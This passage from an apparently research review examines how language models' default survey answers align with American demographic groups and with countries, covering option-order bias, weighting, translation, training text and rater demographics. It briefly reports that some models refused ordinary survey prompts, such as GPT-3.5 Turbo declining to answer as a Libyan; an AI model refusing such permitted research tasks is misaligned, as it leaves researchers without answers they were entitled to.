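OpenAI had trained code-davinci-002 on ordinary text and billions of lines of computer code, and OpenAI's documentation did not explain how else that training differed from davinci's. Santurkar and colleagues didn't test code-davinci-002. Any difference between davinci and the two later models could therefore come from the tuning or from starting with code-davinci-002 instead of davinci.

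The documentation also shows that only text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet text-davinci-002 was already closer to liberals than to conservatives and to high earners than to low earners. It is therefore inaccurate to say, as is common, that reinforcement learning made the models liberal and wealthy. Human judgment did play a part in text-davinci-002's supervised fine-tuning, which used answers written by people and the model's own answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

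The two remaining documented pairs are OpenAI's davinci and text-davinci-001, and AI21's j1-grande and j1-grande-v2-beta. AI21 tuned j1-grande-v2-beta to follow instructions without examples. In the OpenAI pair, the gap between low and high earners shrank from 0.024 to 0.006 but did not reverse. In the AI21 pair, it shrank only from 0.031 to 0.023, and the tuned model's scores stayed close to the base models'. Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may already have been tuned to some extent, in which case the AI21 comparison may understate the effect of tuning.

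### Whether gaps of one to three hundredths exceed the noise

The published group scores have no margins of error, but a rough upper limit for sampling error is easy to work out. Suppose that 500 people in each poll belong to a group. The margin of error of 0.04 worked out earlier for 250 people on one question falls to about 0.028 for 500. In the worst case, the errors on all the questions in one poll point the same way, so only the number of polls reduces them. The margin for the average is then

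0.028 / √15 = 0.007,

and the margin for a gap between two such groups is about 0.010. It would be somewhat larger in practice, because many panelists answer several polls.

The gap of 0.016 between high and low earners for text-davinci-003 is therefore probably not sampling error, and the gap of 0.038 between liberals and conservatives almost certainly isn't. The gap of 0.006 for text-davinci-001 could be sampling error. For groups as small as Mormons or Hindus, even gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 could be due to chance.

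These gaps are also small in practical terms. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 0.016 means the model's answers are 1.6 percentage points closer to one group than to the other.

The prompt had a larger effect than the choice of group. Santurkar and colleagues added an instruction with a dummy question and answer to the prompt for 500 contentious questions. The overall score rose from 0.793 to 0.852 for davinci and fell from 0.699 to 0.684 for text-davinci-003. Ada had been the closest model to the public, but with the new prompt it dropped to fifth and the tuned j1-grande-v2-beta came first. OpenAI's four tuned models were the furthest from the public with either prompt, so the finding that they score low is much more reliable than any ranking of the other five models.

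Santurkar and colleagues also repeated the whole study with the answer options in random order, using the same order for all nine models on each question. The difference between the two groups' scores shows what changed.

| Model | Liberals minus conservatives, original order | Same, random order | High earners minus low earners, original order | Same, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (base) | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.031 | −0.024 |
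| j1-grande-v2-beta | +0.008 | −0.017 | −0.023 | −0.023 |
| davinci (base) | +0.001 | −0.009 | −0.024 | −0.021 |
| text-davinci-001 | +0.008 | +0.030 | −0.006 | +0.002 |
| text-davinci-002 | +0.019 | +0.041 | +0.006 | +0.008 |
| text-davinci-003 | +0.038 | +0.047 | +0.016 | +0.018 |

Randomizing the order of the options hardly changed the results for text-davinci-003, which supports the view that its lean was real. The results for the two documented pairs changed more. With the original order, AI21's tuning appears to have moved the model 0.022 towards liberals, but with random order it moved the model 0.007 the other way. For OpenAI's pair, the shift towards liberals grew from 0.007 to 0.039. The order of the options can evidently create or hide an ideological shift of 0.02 or 0.03.

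### The challenge from evenly spread answers

Three months later, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner published the main challenge to these findings, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They argue that which group a model matches most closely depends more on how evenly each group's answers are spread than on the model.

The study compared 43 models' answers to the 25 American Community Survey questions described earlier with those of about 3.2 million people. The main measure was normalized entropy, which is 1 when answers are spread evenly and 0 when they are unanimous. A 95/5 split on a yes-or-no question has an entropy of 0.29. For Americans, entropy varies widely from question to question. They split almost evenly on whether they are male or female, but nearly all answer no when asked if they have given birth in the past year. For any one base model, the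 entropy was much the same on both questions. It seemed to depend on the model's size and hardly at all on the question.

Much of this came from a preference for the letter A. To measure it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put each question's options in every possible order, up to a maximum of 5,000 orders, or 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. They then calculated

A-bias = share of answers labeled A − 1 / number of options.

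A model that answered by content alone would have an A-bias of zero. All the models had a substantial A-bias, which was about as strong in tuned models as in base models. The smallest models had such a strong bias that they answered A nearly every time. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" alone made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, appear to represent a population with far too many women.

The models probably favor the label A because "A" often begins an English sentence. When the researchers replaced the label B with I, another common first word, small models preferred I. Using labels such as R, S and N somewhat reduced the preference for particular letters, but the models then favored particular positions in the list more strongly.

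Averaging a model's answers over all the orders cancels these preferences. After averaging, base models of every size had entropy close to 1 on every question. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but this did not generally bring them closer to the population's answers. Tuning clearly reduced the distance only in the largest models, those with about 70 billion parameters or more. Eight other prompt styles, tested on the models with public weights, gave similar results.

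A model that spreads its answers almost evenly across the options scores as most similar to the groups whose opinions are most evenly divided. The same pattern appears on the Pew questions and could explain why the base models appear close to low-income moderates.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal lean of tuned models could come from the same biases, but their case for this is weaker. Their best evidence is Llama 2 70B Chat, which followed the pattern on the Pew questions only after they balanced the order. They left OpenAI's models out of the Pew analysis because of the cost of running them and did not test AI21's at all, so the analysis includes none of the nine models that the original claim was about.

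The random-order results of Santurkar and colleagues help fill this gap. They used only one order per question, so a model's preference for a letter does not cancel out within a question. But over 1,498 questions, a model that prefers A will choose the liberal answer about as often as the conservative one. Letter preference is therefore unlikely to explain a lean of 0.047 towards liberals.

How evenly a model spreads its answers could still affect which group it scores closest to. This matters here because the base models were undecided, while text-davinci-003 was strongly one-sided. Suppose one group splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 80/20 in the same direction. An undecided model scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.70 with the second. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.60 and 0.80. The closest group changes even though both models treat the groups'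 politics in the same way.

When two groups share a majority view on a yes-or-no question, the gap between them reverses but stays the same size. On longer scales, the reversed gap is often smaller. So if davinci's answers were close to uniform, reversing its gaps gives a rough upper limit on the gaps that one-sidedness alone would produce. The table applies this to the random-order scores.

| Gap between groups | davinci | Upper limit from one-sidedness | text-davinci-003 |
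|---|---|---|---|
| High earners minus low earners | −0.021 | +0.021 | +0.018 |
| Postgraduates minus people who did not finish high school | −0.026 | +0.026 | +0.039 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | −0.009 | +0.009 | +0.047 |
| Democrats minus Republicans | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.047 |
| 65 and over minus under 30 | −0.031 | +0.031 | −0.017 |

One-sidedness could explain the whole income gap and about two-thirds of the education gap. High earners and postgraduates agree among themselves more than other people do, so a model that always gives a popular answer will tend to score better with them. This leaves little support for the claim that tuning moved OpenAI's models towards the opinions of wealthy people.

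One-sided answers don't seem to explain the political lean. Democrats' and Republicans' answers seem to be spread about equally evenly across the options, so one-sidedness should hardly favor either party, yet text-davinci-003 was much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Using ada in place of davinci gives nearly the same result.

The calculation also changes the finding about older people. Their answers are the least evenly spread of any age group, so a one-sided model should have scored best with them if it gave their majority views. But text-davinci-003 scored worse with them than with people under 30. The base models' poor match with older Americans was largely a product of the measure, while text-davinci-003's poor match seems to reflect a real difference between its answers and theirs.

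The evidence that tuning caused the political lean is mixed. In the documented OpenAI pair, the tuned model, text-davinci-001, was 0.034 closer to Democrats than to Republicans in random order, while the base model, davinci, favored neither party. In the original order, though, both models were about 0.01 closer to Democrats. AI21's tuned model was slightly closer to Republicans in random order. Tuning therefore probably moved OpenAI's models towards Democrats, but not AI21's.

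In a September 2023 policy brief, Santurkar and colleagues restated their broader finding that tuned models were less representative of the public than untuned ones. This correctly describes the spread of answers, at least for OpenAI's models. It does not show that the base models had learned more about what Americans think, because an even spread across the answer options would also have scored as more representative than text-davinci-003. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored other models on the same Pew questions, every one of them was closer to an even spread than to any of the 60 groups.

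They also had models fill in entire questionnaires, with each answer added to the prompt before the next question. They then used a separate program to distinguish these simulated respondents from real ones. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on the census questions and at least 99% of the time on questions from the 2016 American National Election Study. The prompts described no particular person, so this tested the models' default answers.

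### Newer models

Researchers have mostly given newer models different versions of the test, so the 2023 results are hard to extend directly. The closest comparison is the experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel described earlier, in which all six tuned models were by default closer to Democrats on most of the Pew questions tested. This fits the lean of text-davinci-003 and shows that the lean was not limited to OpenAI's early models. But the study had no base versions for comparison, and a single sentence about the person asking was enough to reverse the result.

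Grief-Albert and colleagues used matched pairs of base and tuned models and avoided option letters. They had a base model continue a written interview and answer the survey question in free text, with no answer options in the prompt. They instructed the tuned version to act as a participant. Another language model then sorted the replies into Pew's answer categories. Base models came closer to the human distributions in this test, and a preference for the letter A can't explain that result.

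The sorting was a weak point, however. Its agreement with a human expert was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Random sorting errors make any set of answers look more varied, so they could make a tuned model look less one-sided than it is and understate the advantage of base models. The questions were also all about the economy, so the result may not hold for subjects such as abortion or religion.

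*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tested five newer tuned models on OpinionQA, but asked them to state percentages, so the scores are not comparable with those for default answers. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 for people under 30 and 92.1 for those aged 65 and over. The much smaller OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 68.9 and 62.1.

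Older people were still the hardest age group to match, with an average score across the five models of 82.7, compared with 85.1 for the youngest group, but the gap was tiny in the best model. The models did not share a bias towards graduates. Among the education groups, people who had not finished high school had the lowest score in Claude 3.5, at 88.8, but the highest in OLMo 2, at 69.2. Calibrating the percentages raised OLMo 2's scores to 83.2 for the youngest group and 76.9 for the oldest, but barely changed the gap between them.

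## Comparisons across countries and languages

Language models are now often said to resemble WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. The evidence comes from studies that repeat the American comparison with dozens of countries. Nearly all of these studies tested fine-tuned models. Their results also depend on which countries and questions they could include, the language of the prompt and how much weight each country received.

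### The closest and furthest countries

Durmus and colleagues assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. In 2023 they put the questions to one tuned model from Anthropic and recorded the probability it gave each answer letter. The model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could differ widely even from those. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy, while the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%.

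In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked an OpenAI model questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They call the model GPT, but it was probably a tuned one, since their preliminary trials used ChatGPT. Its answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay. They measured the model's resemblance to each nation by correlating its average answers with those of people there. Among the 49 nations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, resemblance had a correlation of −0.70 with that distance, which accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance. Resemblance had a correlation of 0.85 with income per person, which corresponds to almost three-quarters of the variation.

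*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and May 2024, on the Inglehart–Welzel map of the world's cultures, which reduces ten survey questions to two scales. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. All five models fell on the self-expression side, but they differed on the second scale, with GPT-4o more secular and GPT-4 Turbo more traditional. The two scales capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so a model can share a country's position on the map and still answer many questions differently from its people. The map also compares a model's single fixed answer to each question with a national average,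 which leaves out the spread of opinion.

The models in these three studies are now old. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) tested eight tuned models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, on 144 World Values Survey questions from 66 countries and territories. They asked the models for percentages and scored them with the Wasserstein measure. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862.

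| Study | Model | Closest | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durmus and colleagues | One Anthropic model, tuned | United States, Canada, Australia, parts of Europe and South America | The rest of the world |
| Atari and colleagues | GPT, probably tuned | United States, Uruguay | Ethiopia, Pakistan, Kyrgyzstan |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-4o, tuned | Finland, Andorra, Netherlands | Jordan, Libya, Ghana |
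| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, tuned | United States, Chile, Slovakia | Egypt, Myanmar, Libya |

DeepSeek-R1 had a similarity score of 0.897 with the United States and 0.786 with Egypt. China, where DeepSeek is based, was among the six countries the model resembled least, so a developer's home country does not determine which population its model resembles.

Slovakia seems a surprising match for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and Mongolia ranked next. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model picked up indirect signals about both countries from regional media or from text in other languages. Their data also allow a simpler explanation, that a country may score high partly because its opinions are typical. As a baseline, which the older studies lack, they average all the countries' answers into an "average human" distribution and compare that with each country too. Chile, Slovakia and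 Mongolia are close to the average human, even closer than they are to DeepSeek-R1. The model was about as close to the United States as the average human was, and closer to some other developed countries, but it scored below the baseline for most of the world. GPT-3.5 and two of the other models did not beat the baseline for any country.

The wording of the prompts matters for interpreting these results. Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as "an average human being", and Liu and colleagues asked for percentages based on how humans may respond, so neither prompt simply asked for the model's own answer. If a model told to answer as an average human gives answers typical of Finland, it describes the average human inaccurately, which is a different fault from giving Finnish answers by default. Atari and colleagues found more direct evidence of that inaccuracy. When they asked GPT how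 an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", it mostly listed personal traits, as people in WEIRD societies do. People elsewhere are more likely to mention family and social roles.

Newer studies have found similar patterns. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgments with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and found the best match in WEIRD countries. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested the tuned models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The models' default answers in English differed visibly from those of people in countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, especially on religion and other social values.

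### Naming a country in the prompt

Naming a country in the prompt usually moves a model's answers toward that country's. Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as an average human being born and living in a given country. GPT-4o's average distance to the 107 countries and territories on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the match improved for only 71% of countries with GPT-4o and 81% with GPT-4 Turbo, the highest share among the models. For Finland, the prompt increased GPT-4o's distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

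Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country can also make it overshoot, turning a real difference from its default answer into a stereotype. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, compared with about 31% of Russians who chose that answer. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%, about 43 points too high, and the model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of only 0.5%, although 42% of Russians chose that answer.

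Wedgwood and colleagues compared three ways of mentioning a country in a prompt. They told the model that the user comes from there, asked it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. They used 101 questions and 13 combinations of language and country. The table shows how much closer the answers were to people's answers than the default English answers were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum distance.

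| Model | Language only | User's country | Answer as a person | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced the original distance of 0.343 by about a fifth, more than twice the reduction from asking it to role-play. Gemini's gain is less certain, because the model gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts and refused much more often in some languages than in others. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and attitudes to work. Trust in institutions and views about democracy remained difficult to predict, perhaps because they depend more on a country's recent politics than on its reputation.

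The remaining distances overstate how far the models are from the populations. The study has 21,008 rows, one answer for each combination of model, prompt, question and country. A single answer can't match the range of opinion in a divided public, so the distances are better evidence of the direction of change than of how close a model is to a population.

### Changing the language

Asking a question in a country's language hardly brings a model's answers closer to those of people there, and for three of the four models in the table above it makes the match slightly worse. This matters because a user in Cairo is more likely to write in Arabic than to mention being Egyptian. Durmus and colleagues found the same in 2023 with Russian, Chinese and Turkish. When they asked in Russian, the model's answers were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.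 Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) argue in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model skilled in a language does not necessarily reflect the values of its speakers.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested eight languages in ten countries, and switching to the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 cases. The figures below are averages over their eight models.

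| Prompt | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| China, in English | 0.812 | 0.836 |
| China, in Chinese | 0.837 | 0.859 |
| Germany, in English | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Germany, in German | 0.861 | 0.877 |

In both countries, changing the language helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more. The gains were small, about two percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The 240 cases reuse the same questions, models and countries, so they amount to far fewer than 240 independent tests.

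The different tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues asked how humans may respond, and asking in Chinese suggests which humans the researcher means. In the language-only condition, Wedgwood and colleagues asked the models for their own answers, which are less likely to depend on the language of the question. If so, the language of a prompt affects whose opinions a model estimates but does little to change its default answers. Language is also a poor guide to a country when many countries share it. Liu and colleagues found that prompts in Spanish could move a model toward the average opinion of the Spanish-speaking world rather than that of a particular country, such as Uruguay.

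Vicario and colleagues found that their model's moral judgments changed with the language, but the changes did not reproduce the differences between countries.

### Translation as measurement error

People may answer a translated question differently from the original even if their opinions are the same. Suppose one country's translation of "somewhat agree" is a little too strong, so 10% of all respondents choose the neutral option instead. The survey then records 10 percentage points less agreement than it would have with an exact translation. A researcher who prompts a model in English and compares its answers with that survey will find that the model overstates agreement by 10 points, even if it reproduces the country's opinions perfectly.

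The official translation is the better choice for the prompt because it gives the model the same words as the respondents, while a new translation adds a third wording that no respondent has seen. Even with the official translation, the two errors cancel only if the stronger phrase shifts the model's answers as it shifts people's, and the evidence on response effects gives little reason to expect that.

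The studies got their translated questions from different sources. Liu and colleagues used the survey's own translations, which cover every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language, and used GPT-4 to translate only the instructions. Durmus and colleagues had the model they were testing translate the questions. Native speakers, including some of the researchers, rated 100 of these translations in each language and gave average scores between 4.62 and 4.88 out of 5. These scores rule out gross errors, but a fluent translation can still make an answer option slightly stronger or weaker, which is enough to shift the distribution of answers.

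A question Durmus and colleagues used, about whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests, illustrates the difficulty. When the question was in Turkish, the model's answer favored free speech. When it was in English and asked how someone from Turkey would answer, the model's answer was that the government should be able to prevent such statements, which was also the view of 57% of Turkish respondents. The Turkish wording, the language itself and the lack of any mention of Turkey in the Turkish prompt could each have contributed to the difference. A researcher could estimate the effect of wording by comparing the model's answers to two independent Turkish translations. If these differ from each other as much as the Turkish and English answers do, there is no evidence that language has an effect beyond wording.

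Matching people to the language of the prompt also narrows the population that the results describe. Wedgwood and colleagues compare the answers to each prompt with those of people the survey interviewed in the same language. Their figures for Kenya therefore describe Kenyans interviewed in English, those for Canada describe French-speaking Canadians, and those for India describe people interviewed in Hindi. This is sensible for a study of language, but Kenyans who choose English may well be more educated than other Kenyans, so the results do not describe the whole country.

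### Missing countries, questions and years

A comparison can't match a model to a country that is missing from the survey data. The latest wave of the World Values Survey, as Liu and colleagues list it, includes Andorra, Macau and the Maldives but not France, Italy, Spain or Poland. The only sub-Saharan African countries in it are Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Survey researchers call this coverage error, and it affects every statement about the "closest country". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) needed human data from the countries where its models were made, and used Slovakia as a substitute for another Central European state. The two countries may well be similar, but the degree of similarity can't be measured from this survey.

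A country can be placed on the cultural map only if it has answers to all ten questions, which include whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. Tao and colleagues had to leave out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because at least one of the ten had no valid answers there. They do not say which question was missing, but all five countries have Muslim majorities, and sensitive questions are the most likely to go unasked. Libya had no score for GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model refused to answer the question about homosexuality as a Libyan under all ten wordings of the prompt. The five missing countries probably lie far from the models on the map, since Jordan and Libya do. If so, the true average distance between the models and the countries is larger than the published one.

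Pew supplies 86% of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, but it doesn't ask every question in every country. Durmus and colleagues score each country on the questions its people answered, so two countries' scores can rest on different sets of questions. If Pew asked one country mainly about economic threats and another mainly about sexual morality, the first might score higher simply because its questions were easier to match. A fair ranking would use only questions that all the ranked countries answered, which would mean dropping many questions.

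Researchers also remove questions that make no sense for a model. Liu and colleagues dropped 115 of the World Values Survey's 259 questions, including those about recent experiences and those that assume a nationality, such as one about the risk of punishment for bribery "in this country". Wedgwood and colleagues excluded questions about national parties and life satisfaction. These decisions are reasonable, but the remaining questions concern general values more than the issues people vote on in their own countries.

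Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest survey wave better than the two before it, which go back to 2005. But they tested this only for countries that the models had matched well in the latest wave. Countries chosen this way will tend to match worse in the other waves, even if the models favor no period. Repeating the test with all the countries, or with countries chosen by their match in an earlier wave, would show how much of the result remains.

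### How much each country should count

Statements about regions or about humanity require an average over countries. One can give each country equal weight or weight it by population, and the answer can depend on the choice. Suppose a model says yes to a question 55% of the time, and two regions contain two countries each:

| Country | Region | Population | Says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 20 million | 70% |
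| B | North | 80 million | 45% |
| C | South | 20 million | 20% |
| D | South | 180 million | 60% |

With equal weights, the North averages (70 + 45) / 2 = 57.5% and the South (20 + 60) / 2 = 40%. The model's 55% is 2.5 points from the North and 15 from the South, so it seems to share the North's opinions. Weighting the same survey data by population changes the North's figure to 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45 = 50% and the South's to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 56%. The model's answers are unchanged, but its figure is now 5 points from the North and 1 from the South.

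An "average human" baseline also depends on how countries are weighted. In the example, the baseline would be 49% yes with equal weights and 54% with population weights, so the model would be either 6 points or 1 point away. Pooling the respondents doesn't solve this. It comes close to equal weights, because the World Values Survey interviews a thousand or a few thousand people in most countries, whatever their size. Under equal weights, one Andorran counts as much as about 17,000 Indians, since Andorra has some 80,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion.

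Weighting countries equally suits questions about cultures, such as whether resemblance declines with cultural distance. The finding that 71% of countries benefited from a country prompt also counts each country equally, so it doesn't mean that 71% of the world's people would benefit. Claims about humanity should weight countries by population, but the result then depends heavily on a few samples. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so a 10-point error in its survey would move a global figure by almost 2 points. It is safest to report both versions and treat a ranking that changes between them as unsettled.

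### Tuned models and base models

The evidence on tuned models is more consistent about which countries are furthest from them than about which are closest. Libya is among the furthest from both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and Jordan is near the bottom for both, even though different companies made the models and different researchers tested them with different methods. The closest countries vary more and include Finland, Uruguay and Chile. "WEIRD" also combines features that tend to occur together, so a ranking of countries can't show whether wealth, democracy or the amount of text in English is responsible. The data support the narrower claim that tuned models give more liberal answers about religion, family and gender than people in many poorer and more religious countries do, and that on these subjects they are closer to people in rich Western countries.

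GPT's answers also resemble those from WEIRD countries only in part. When Atari and colleagues broke the answers down into their main dimensions of variation, GPT was close to WEIRD countries on the first two but was an outlier compared with every human population on the third and fourth.

Much less is known about base models. None of these studies put bare survey questions to a model that was clearly a base model. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of preference tuning and found no strong effect on which countries their model resembled. The pattern may therefore come from an earlier stage of training, but their comparison did not isolate the base model.

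The best direct evidence comes from *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), which compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with tuned versions of it and with other tuned models. Each model answered six World Values Survey questions as respondents from 12 countries, using profiles of about 60 words that gave their age, sex, country, religion and general outlook. The base model's answers were spread 22% more widely than people's, while every tuned model's were spread more narrowly. The base model also had the smallest average distance from the human distributions, 0.52 steps on the answer scale compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o, but with only six questions the margins of error overlap widely. During tuning, a gap opened between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries and the others in how much of the human spread the models reproduced.

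Because the profiles stated the person's country and much of their outlook, this experiment tests imitation and does not show which country a base model resembles by default. Asking the questions without a profile might not show this either. If a base model's answers are almost evenly spread, as they were on the American questions, the countries closest to it may just be those where opinion is most divided. A researcher would again need to compare the ranking of countries with the ranking that evenly spread answers would produce.

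## Whose writing and whose judgments enter training

Asking who wrote a model's training text and who made the judgments used to tune it is like asking who answered a survey. The comparison can help explain the model's answers, but survey researchers start with a target population, and AI developers have rarely named one.

### Who writes the training text

Most training text comes from the web. About a quarter of the world's people are not online, so they had almost no chance of contributing directly, a problem survey researchers call coverage error. Many others read without ever posting, which resembles nonresponse. Those who do write contribute very unequal amounts. In 2019 Pew reported that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults.

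Suppose that 70% of the active tenth support a policy, compared with 45% of the other users. Support among all users is then 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 45 = 47.5%. If every tweet expressed its author's view of the policy, 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 45 = 65% of tweets would support it, which is 17.5 points too high.

The developer also chooses how much each source counts. OpenAI published the mix of training data for GPT-3, the base model it sold as davinci. About 93% of the words were English, a language that fewer than one in five people speak. Most of the collection was ordinary web pages, but training went through those only 0.44 times on average, compared with 2.9 times for pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and 3.4 times for English Wikipedia. A word on one of the Reddit-linked pages therefore counted more than six times as much as a word on an ordinary page. OpenAI also used a filter that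 favored web pages resembling its preferred sources and left some pages out entirely.

OpenAI chose these weights to improve the quality of the text, not to match a population. They still gave some people's writing more influence than others', since Reddit's American users at the time were mostly young men and most Wikipedia editors are men. Duplicates can have the same effect by accident, because a news agency's article that appears on 300 sites counts 300 times unless the developer removes the extra copies.

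Pollsters correct for unequal representation by comparing their respondents with a census, but this won't work for training text. Most web pages don't give the author's age, education or politics. Many have no single author, and some have authors who died long ago. Unlike a survey answer, a page may not express its author's own opinion, since a novelist writes the villain's lines as well as the hero's. Even if a developer knew everything about the authors, they would still have to decide whether the text should represent Americans, English speakers or everyone alive.

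People who don't write still appear in the training text because journalists, researchers and relatives write about them. A base model can learn something about the opinions of Ethiopian farmers this way, although in other people's words.

### Changing the text changes the predicted answers

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, tested whether models trained on different news would predict the answers of different audiences. They started with BERT, an early Google model trained only on Wikipedia and books to fill in missing words. They then trained each copy of it on a week of coronavirus news from a single outlet (CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or National Public Radio), which averaged only 384 articles.

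Each copy then completed sentences based on Pew survey questions, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". Chu and colleagues scored each answer by dividing its probability after the extra training, counting synonyms, by its probability before. They compared these scores with the answers of each outlet's audience in surveys from March to June 2020. The correlation was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.55), compared with 0.27 (0.15 to 0.39) for BERT without the news.

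The copy trained on Fox News predicted that more people would call the virus a minor threat than the copy trained on CNN predicted. When Chu and colleagues looked up the training sentences closest in meaning to "the virus is a minor threat", more of the Fox sentences than the CNN sentences supported that claim.

A correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation in answers unexplained. It also pools the four outlets, so some of the improvement could come from training on pandemic news from any outlet. But the scores predicted answers better for audiences that followed coronavirus news closely, as expected if the content of the news matters. Chu and colleagues stress that they did not measure causes.

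The method did much worse on consumer confidence. Over 24 months of surveys with 22 questions about the economy, the correlation was 0.10. It was 0.38 for questions about how the wider economy had changed, but −0.27 for questions about how respondents' own situation had changed, which news reports contain little about.

Journalists wrote the text in this experiment, and the models predicted the answers of the journalists' audience. CNN's staff are not a sample of CNN's viewers, yet their writing helped predict the viewers' answers. The demographics of web authors are therefore a poor guide to whose opinions a base model will reproduce. The topics these authors wrote about, and who shares the views they reported, may matter more.

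### The people who rated InstructGPT

Raters are easier to study than web authors because developers hire them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the raters for InstructGPT, an early tuned version of GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. It was hiring people to apply a standard, whereas an opinion poll that selected respondents this way would have a badly biased sample.

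OpenAI sent the raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied.

| Characteristic | Share of those who replied |
|---|---|
| Under 35 | 74% |
| 65 or over | 0% |
| Undergraduate degree or higher | 89% |
| Female | 44% |
| Southeast Asian | 53% |
| White | 32% |
| Filipino nationality | 22% |
| Bangladeshi nationality | 22% |
| American nationality | 17% |

These figures cover only 19 of the 40 raters, 17 of whom had a degree. The share of the whole team with a degree could be anywhere from 43% to 95%, depending on the other 21. The published results don't cover politics or income, so they can't show that OpenAI's tuned models lean liberal because their raters did.

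Few of the raters' judgments concerned opinions. Of the prompts used to train the reward model, 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgment. Most were everyday requests, such as writing a story or summarizing an article. If the raters' politics affected the model's answers to survey questions, the influence must have come mostly from those few judgments or from judgments about other subjects.

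OpenAI checked whether the results depended on particular raters. It hired a second group from the same companies without giving them the screening test, and they also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. In another test, it divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the omitted group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The preferences were evidently not limited to a few individuals, but everyone in both tests came from the same labor market, so neither test shows how retired Americans, for example, would have judged the answers.

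### How the choice of raters changes the winner

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited a much more varied group, paying 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. They asked each person to hold six conversations, with two on any subject, two about personal values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

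For the US and the UK, Kirk and colleagues used samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, though some imbalance remained. All participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, so these are opt-in samples with the weaknesses described earlier. Participants also had to speak English. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, point out that over 65% of PRISM's participants were white and over 40% came from the US or the UK.

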